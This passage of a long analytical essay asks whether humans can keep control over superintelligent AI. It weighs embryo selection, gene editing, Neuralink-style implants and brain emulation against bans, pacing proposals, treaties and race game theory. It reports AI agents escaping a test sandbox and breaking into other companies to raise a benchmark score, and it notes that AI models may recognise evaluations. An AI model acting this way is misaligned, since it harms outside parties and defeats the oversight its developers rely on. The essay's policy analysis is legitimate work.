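Ray Kurzweil responded within days to press reports of Stephen Hawking's remarks. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001), he called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow" and predicted that machines would pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. That generation would have turned 18 around 2019, and machines had not passed the human level by then. He also considered gene therapy for adults, which would avoid the wait, but thought a brain built from DNA could never keep up, because electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons and no change to the genes would alter the brain's basic design.

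Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about direct connections and wanted to make them with nanobots, microscopic robots that nobody has yet built. The nanobots would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with its neurons. They could create trillions of new connections and link the brain to artificial forms of thinking.

Even this, he wrote, would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until around the middle of the century. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would end up almost entirely nonbiological, which would make the biological part "pretty trivial". Kurzweil did not regret this, because he saw AI as a product of human intelligence and its growth as the next step in evolution. His case for merging therefore offers little to someone who wants biological humans to stay ahead, since it would have people become part of the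 AI that overtakes them.

### Embryo selection

The genetic method closest to practical use is embryo selection, which does not alter DNA. In IVF treatment, a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It can then add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score for a trait such as intelligence. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score, but they can only choose among the genetic combinations they happen to produce.

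The average gain in IQ points depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score:

gain = m × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula halves r² because siblings differ genetically about half as much as strangers do. The number m is how far the best of a group is likely to be above the group's average, about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

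Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, made estimates that correspond to a score predicting half of all variation. No score was that good then, or is now. The table compares their estimates with the formula's results for weaker scores:

| Number of embryos | Score predicts half of variation | Score predicts a third | Score predicts a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
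| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 15.4 points | 5.9 points |

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points, but five generations take more than a century.

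Later work has lowered expectations. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points, based on the common genetic variants that scores use. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated that the scores then available would add only about 2.5 points. The American company Heliospect claimed in 2024 that it could add more than 6 points with ten embryos. Nobody can yet check such claims in adults, because the first known baby born after this kind of screening, which was for disease, was born in 2020. Scores also tend to predict less well within families than between them, because they partly reflect the home environment. Many couples also have far fewer than ten usable embryos.

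A second technology, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, could change these numbers by letting parents choose among hundreds of embryos or letting laboratories breed several generations of cells before anyone is born. Researchers have produced healthy mice from such eggs, but no human baby. In 2025, a team in Oregon made human eggs by a related method that uses the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method worked tomorrow, the first children born from it would need 18 years to grow up.

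### Gene editing

Gene editing, unlike embryo selection, can introduce variants that neither parent has. Its successes so far have been in treating diseases caused by a fault in one gene. Since 2023, regulators have approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors edit a patient's blood-forming cells outside the body. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disorder with an edit designed specifically for him.

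Intelligence is a much harder target for gene editing because thousands of variants influence it, and even the strongest common ones seem to shift a person's score by only a fraction of a point. Researchers often know that a stretch of DNA is associated with higher scores without knowing which variant in it is responsible. Many variants also affect other traits, so an edit meant to raise intelligence might increase the risk of an illness.

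Errors also accumulate. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working cleanly, the chance that 100 edits would all do so is about 37 per cent, and for 500 edits it is less than 1 per cent. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of twins from edited embryos in 2018, had tried to change a single gene, but his data suggested that the edits were not the ones he intended and did not reach every cell. Editing an adult would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the edits would have to reach billions of neurons in a developed brain.

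Genetic enhancement might still help people stay in charge even if it didn't make them more capable than AI. A generation with more gifted scientists could be better at designing safeguards and spotting an AI's mistakes. This would help only if those scientists finished school before anyone built a superintelligence.

### Musk's argument for a faster link

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build one. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports that he presented the interface's medical uses as a step towards securing humanity's future "relative to AI".

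Like Russell, Musk starts by comparing people with other primates. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said he expected AI to substantially exceed human intelligence, which could leave people in the position of gorillas. He has since added that even a benign AI would leave people behind, because they could no longer take part in what it did.

Musk thinks the obstacle is slow communication. In his view, phones and computers are already an extra layer of a person's mind, but people can send information to them only as fast as they can type or talk. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, quotes him comparing an AI that communicates at terabits per second with a human who manages a few bits. For the AI, he said, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". He believes a much faster link would allow a symbiosis in which human and AI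 think together.

The argument for a faster link between brain and computer holds only if people can think much faster than they can type or speak. If thinking is itself slow, the link will be idle most of the time.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so this rate means picking one of about a thousand possible actions every second. For example, an expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second.

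Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one means taking in about 65 bits. The record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. People memorising a shuffled pack of cards or playing the computer game *StarCraft* at championship level reach similar rates.

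The senses are not the bottleneck either. The light-detecting cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain uses only a tiny part of this to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister conclude that the limit lies inside the brain, which seems to pursue only one train of thought at a time. They call the belief that our thoughts are much richer than what we can express "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already carry.

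The figure is only a rough average. Their own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) shows that the rate depends heavily on what one counts, since speech carries about 39 bits per second measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. Even 40 bits per second would be only four times the original estimate, while Musk's comparison with AI involves a gap of many billions.

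The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for the *New York Times*, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would make the rate vastly higher. Sauerbrei still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and conscious thought is what Musk wants to share with an AI.

A more serious gap is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies to do set tasks. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, which only experiments could measure, but thinks a stream many times faster than behaviour is unlikely because the brain evolved to control a body with its own delays. On this view, a direct link could plausibly bring modest gains but not a thousandfold one.

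Matt Angle argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that an implant may need thousands of electrodes to detect a ten-bit decision reliably, just as a police camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle heads the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest. His argument is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, but it doesn't show that healthy people have more to transmit.

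A low rate is also less of a handicap than Musk suggests. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot to someone who shares the speaker's language and situation. A director can start a year's work with one instruction, and anyone can veto a plan with a single bit. To stay in charge of AI, people need to know when to veto a plan. That depends on how fast they can understand it, which a faster channel out of the brain would not improve.

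A device that wrote knowledge straight into the brain could help with understanding. Jiang argues that physical skills cannot transfer this way. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would not suit another person's hands, muscles and habits, so the recipient would still have to practise. Whether an implant could ever install factual knowledge is an open question.

### Implants in late 2026

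So far, companies have tested implants on people who have lost abilities, not on healthy people seeking new ones. Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) counts 21 participants by the end of January 2026, and Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports more than 30 by late November. The company had just received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. The trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can use the implant to operate digital devices and live more independently. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the permission does not cover sale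 of the implant.

Neuralink's participants move a cursor by trying to move a hand or imagining the movement. According to Tesla Mag, an able-bodied person with a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These are the company's own figures for its best users. They are impressive for people who cannot move their hands, but they almost exactly match the speed Zheng and Meister consider normal for everyone.

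Musk told an interviewer in August 2024 that someone with an implant would outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two. According to rates Neuralink published in January 2026, its fastest users were only slightly faster than an ordinary person with a mouse. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company claimed a new performance record in October, after training its software on recordings from participants.

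*Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (Chip.pl, 2026) describes the test that has come closest yet to Musk's symbiosis. A participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to instruct Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies that can carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. Neuralink has not published the speed or accuracy of either system. This restores a great deal to someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person could give Grok the same instructions aloud.

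Other companies are trying different methods. Synchron threads its electrodes into the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. It had implanted its device in ten people by 2025. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026. It hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and engineered molecules, without placing electrodes in brain tissue, and its stated purpose includes linking human and artificial intelligence. At its launch, it had no product and described its work as long-term research.

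Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant. To obtain this figure, researchers played sequences of sounds to sheep and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The test measured how much the device could record, not how much anyone could say with it. The rates below come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little:

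| Activity or device | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Spoken English, measured by words | 13 |
| Experimental visual interface without surgery | At most 0.83 |
| Implant that reads imagined handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Implant that reads attempted speech (2023) | About 5 |
| Neuralink cursor control, best user reported in January 2026 | Over 10 |
| Paradromics implant in sheep | Over 200 |

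The figure for the visual interface comes from *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), in which a user selected one of ten targets every four seconds. Devices this slow offer healthy people nothing that a keyboard doesn't, and the faster ones require brain surgery. Kenneth Shepard, who works on these interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that regulators approve an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks. Musk accepts that thousands of people would have to use the device safely for years before Neuralink offered it to healthy people. In 2018, he expected his larger aim to take about a decade.

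### Whether merging would keep people in charge

Even if someone overcame all these technical limits, the human could still slow the joint system down. If an AI makes a plan in one minute and its human partner takes nine minutes to judge it, the pair need ten minutes. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, they still need just over nine, while an equally fast rival AI with no human partner finishes in less than a second. Unless the human meets the conditions for a useful partnership, competition will reward people who let the AI decide.

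Kurzweil would reply that the machine half is also part of the person, so nobody has lost control when it decides. This is convincing if the machine half serves the person's own aims, as a good memory does, but not if it serves its manufacturer. A more modest reply is that speed matters less for a few important decisions, such as whether to go to war. People could accept slow human judgement there if their rivals did the same.

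Control of the device is a problem even for today's users. Jiang warns that a sensitive implant could detect words a person considered but rejected, or feelings they had not chosen to reveal. Users therefore need a way to confirm what counts as their own expression. In Neuralink's speech trial, participants used to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding. Chip.pl reports that a new system detects from brain activity when the user intends to speak. This helps people who are losing the use of their muscles, but it also means they rely on software to determine when they want to be heard.

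An implant that only records brain activity cannot insert a thought, though its software could still produce words the user didn't intend. An implant that stimulates the brain might directly influence mood or choices. Depending on a supplier is another danger. Zheng and Meister recall that the main companies behind retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

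Defenders of implants answer that laws and good design can protect users. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Designers can also build implants that process signals inside the device and have an off switch the user controls. These measures would work best for implants that people could do without, because someone who relied on an implant for work, memory and friendships would find it hard to switch off, even with a legal right to do so.

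The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that a person who merges with AI in order to survive may not survive the merger. If having the same brain is what makes you the same person over time, then replacing enough of it ends your life, even if the result remembers your childhood. If it is the pattern of your memories and ways of thinking, a radical enhancement might change that pattern so much that you no longer exist. The pattern also cannot be sufficient by itself, because a machine could in principle copy it while you were still alive, and you and the copy could not both be you. Schneider does not object to every implant, but she argues that people should be cautious about radical changes because nobody knows which theory of the self is true.

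Chalmers has given the best-known reply. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of a person's brain each month with circuits that did exactly the same job, the whole brain would be artificial after 100 months, yet it is hard to believe that the person would die in any particular month. But enhancement differs from this case because the new parts are worth having only if they do something the old ones could not. Another reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that strict identity is not what matters in survival. If a future being continues your memories, plans and character, you have most of what you should want. Someone who accepts this can welcome a gradual merger, but still has reason to reject one that replaces their plans with better ones.

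Even a successful merger could subordinate some humans to others. Musk told Axios that he wanted to prevent governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. Yet companies would make the implants, and the first healthy buyers would probably be rich. If enhanced people gained a large advantage in business and politics, everyone else would risk being subordinated to them, as Musk fears humans could be to AI. Genetic advantages could also pass to the next generation.

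A lead of a few years could be enough for the first users of brain enhancements to secure their position, even if access widens in the long run. The usual argument that it will widen is that prices fall, as they did for mobile phones, and that governments could pay for enhancement as they pay for schools. This may be right, but wide access would also put pressure on people to accept enhancement. If most applicants for a job had implants, an employer might expect one, and people who wanted to keep their brains as they were would harm their careers by refusing.

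### Brain emulation

Emulation would be the fullest way for something human to match AI's speed, because it would remove the slow biological brain altogether. An emulated person might run thousands of times faster than a brain and copy themselves, while keeping human memories and values.

Mapping and simulating a human brain is still far beyond current technology. Researchers first mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and they still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. In 2024, a large collaboration completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Simple simulations based on this map have correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Scientists at Harvard and Google have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain,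 using 1.4 petabytes of data, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

A map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, including how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that the brain would be reverse-engineered within thirty years, which now looks unlikely unless AI speeds up the work, in which case the AI would already be ahead. Current mapping methods also require cutting the brain into thin slices, which would kill the person. Schneider's doubt therefore applies in full, because whether the person wakes up in the computer depends on which theory of identity is true. Whoever owned that computer could pause, copy or edit the emulation.

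## Slowing AI so that humans stay in charge

If people cannot raise their own abilities to match AI, they could limit AI instead. Some who favour restraint would ban superintelligence, so that nobody builds an AI that people cannot control. Others would let AI keep improving, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Still others would allow very capable AI only as a tool that depends on human direction.

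### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first to sign.

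*Statement on Superintelligence* (donlineuk, 2025) reproduces the accompanying text, which gives disempowerment, extinction and the loss of freedom, dignity and control as reasons for concern. A ban would protect human agency by preventing anyone from building an AI that people could not overrule. The condition about public support gives people a say in a decision that a few companies would otherwise make. The public could still refuse a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it would be safe.

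The Statement is a single sentence and does not explain how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before building one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop development well short of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so companies have already exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

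A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what originally took 81 times as much computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which makes their treaty far more intrusive than a rule about chips alone. They think the halt might last for decades, and they concede that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

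In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, whereas the Statement's signatories would lift their ban once both conditions held. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in force, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

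### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures according to Willison (2026).

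The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes clear that they wanted the means to slow AI if this ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown as CNN's headline suggests. thezvi defends this request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, arguing that companies and governments that wait for an emergency will be too late to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

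In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress now, though not for a halt to training models. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He believed that with current models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

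Amodei turned this into a proposal for a law on 30 November. Its main restriction, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a much more capable new model could do safety work but not help develop the next frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait, and could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei suggested no figures for those levels.

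A compulsory wait would limit acceleration as long training runs do in the growth model, but 90 days is not long. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow four generations of models a year, and if each were twice as capable as the last, capability would rise sixteenfold. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI therefore has a point when he objects, in Common Dreams, that the proposal would let progress accelerate dramatically from its present rate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more direct limit, a cap on the capability of any AI that a company uses to automate AI research. The cap could rise over time.

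Hours after Amodei's proposal appeared, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which recommends limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits address the difficulty with the patient and her surgeon, whose arrangement may not work across a gap as wide as the one between a mouse and a human. OpenAI would keep the gap narrow enough for human control, but leaves society to decide how narrow that is.

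### Capable tools without full autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (doing mental tasks well). He would keep developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people, but would allow systems with any two. For example, developers could build a program that designs proteins far better than any chemist, or a broadly knowledgeable assistant that needs constant human oversight.

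Governments would enforce this by capping the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, partly through security features built into the chips. A developer whose system combined the three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. Aguirre hopes this would lead the industry to invest in tools.

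Aguirre's proposal covers more of the ways people could lose agency than the others do. An AI that lacks one of the properties cannot simply take a person's place, so companies and governments would still need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear in gradual disempowerment. Aguirre argues that AGI would concentrate power and displace people even if it reliably did what its owners wanted, so he does not think solving the technical problem of control would be enough.

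Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate, because it depends largely on how people use a model. A programmer can turn a general assistant into an agent by connecting it to other software. Companies sell agents because customers want them. Tools can also do so much of the thinking that their users can no longer judge the results, which leaves those users in the position of the minister who signs whatever his experts draft.

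### Two developers and the temptation to race

Developers who fear superintelligence may still race to build it. Suppose that two of them, A and B, must each choose between slowing down and racing, and that they value the outcomes as follows:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

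The outcome can change if developers fear that racing alone would make them lose control of their AI. Suppose this fear lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. Neither developer now wants to race while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Two developers who fear losing control will therefore still race if each doubts that the other will slow down. A developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated will also race, because it still values racing alone at 5.

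Verification can replace some of this trust. In the version without fear, suppose both developers have agreed to slow down and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early. If they catch one, the other developer also starts to race and both get 1, so cheating is worth 5 − 4d on average. This is less than the 4 each gets by keeping the agreement if inspectors catch more than one cheat in four, so even developers with no fear of AI would then keep it. In the version with fear, inspectors who caught half of all cheats would reduce the confidence A needs in B from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

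These figures assume that the honest developer can catch up once the inspectors raise the alarm. The faster AI can improve itself, the less time inspectors have.

Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors could monitor how known chips are used. Research into algorithms is much harder to detect because it may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Amodei would measure capability instead of computing power, which accounts for improvements in algorithms but relies on tests that an AI may recognise as tests.

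Amodei's embedded evaluators would check a company from inside, as bank supervisors do. Six METR researchers began working this way at Anthropic in mid-October and were still doing so in late November, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's findings for commercial reasons. A rival would need that evidence to decide whether to trust Anthropic.

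### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom argues against a long delay in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. If people have 40 more years to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, building it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent.

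That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The value of a delay depends instead on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, that success would end ordinary deaths, and that 0.8 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. A one-year delay then saves lives if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7 points. Waiting more than about 28 years would lead to more expected deaths than launching today, even if it removed the risk entirely.

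By this reasoning, the year or two that Amodei wants is easy to justify, but a ban lasting several decades is not. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The calculation covers only the survival of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations, so anyone who gives those lives weight should accept a much longer delay. Someone who values agency for its own sake may refuse a long life under an AI's authority. Aguirre would question the choice itself, since he thinks specialised tools could deliver much of the new medicine without AGI.

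### Less careful developers and rival states

If one developer slows down, another may take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore insist on a worldwide agreement.

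*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the threat from authoritarian states. Amodei would accept a slowdown only if America kept its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft. These measures might preserve a lead for a while, but they make the agreement he hopes for harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global rule-making.

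thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and better verification could answer it. If he would not, he believes that the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks even without a rival, and he would need to defend that belief separately. Other supporters of a pause think people give up on China too easily. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, points out in Common Dreams that extinction would affect the Chinese as well.

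### Power for whoever enforces the limit

An authority that can stop everyone else from building powerful AI is itself very powerful. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei says much about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

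Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that AI companies need restraint but objects to letting them design it, especially when Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Anthropic's lobbying gives this objection some support. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says the only federal bill the company had backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

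Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies and let individual states impose stricter rules, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint. A more basic reply is that people can restrain a regulator by taking it to court or electing a government that will replace its leaders, and neither would work against a superintelligence. This reply fails if the regulator's government keeps the most powerful AI for itself while forbidding it to others. A ban is safer than pacing here, provided it also binds the governments that enforce it. Aguirre adds that an unrestrained race would also concentrate power, in the few companies that could afford to take part.

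### Doubt about the danger

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the real danger is authoritarian people using AI. If she is right about superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence alone would place almost no burden on developers, because nobody could build it anyway. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would still be a heavy burden, since it also limits ordinary training and research. Amodei's thresholds would be a lighter one, because a model that never became dangerous would seldom trigger them.

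Thresholds work only if someone detects the danger in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do later, so companies could continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

Others doubt the motives of those giving the warnings. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei should not run an AI company if he really thinks the technology might wipe people out. Amodei answers that refusing to build the technology would leave that to others. His motives are a reason to have outsiders check Anthropic's claims, but they do not show whether the danger is real. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about the danger because agents pursued a high score by means nobody had authorised, though this falls far short of a superintelligence taking control.

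### Pauses, accords and talks in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to stop training for a time. In September the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI in the first 14 days after training. Amodei admits that this is much less than he wants the law to require. Critics said Anthropic had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as restraint.

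Work on new models continued throughout. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic released its most powerful models so far on 9 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk had said after Amodei's first essay that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but were unlikely to slow their research. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does not slow self-improvement if the company uses the model internally. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled over the past year, mostly because of its own AI.

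Governments did less. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how fast or how far AI may advance. In the two-developer example, auditors could make it easier for each developer to trust that its rival was keeping a promise to slow down, but the companies have not made that promise.

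A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It does not let either country inspect the other's data centres, and Scher and colleagues consider such inspections essential.

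Trump refused to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in response to Amodei's September essay, and he later vowed never to "stifle" the technology. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to leave its "default path", but the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a wider halt with China. Punto Informatico wrote that a law was more likely after the Democrats won control of Congress that month. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

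## Whether to hand control to a benevolent AI

People who would limit AI want to keep humans in charge of it, but other writers doubt that this should be the goal. They either reject step 3 of the argument, the claim that living under a far more intelligent AI would be a grave loss even if it treated people well, or think the loss is worth bearing. Some favour a handover, a deliberate transfer of final authority over society from humans to AI.

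In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes support for handover from "successionism", the belief that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Supporters of handover want people to flourish, and think an aligned AI might look after people better than they look after themselves.

### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the best-known modern account of why a kind ruler can still make people unfree. His 1997 book *Republicanism* defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to answer for it, even if it never interferes. A slave whose gentle master lets him do what he likes is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission. Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham held an older view, that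 people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. By that standard, the slave could be freer than a citizen who has to pay taxes.

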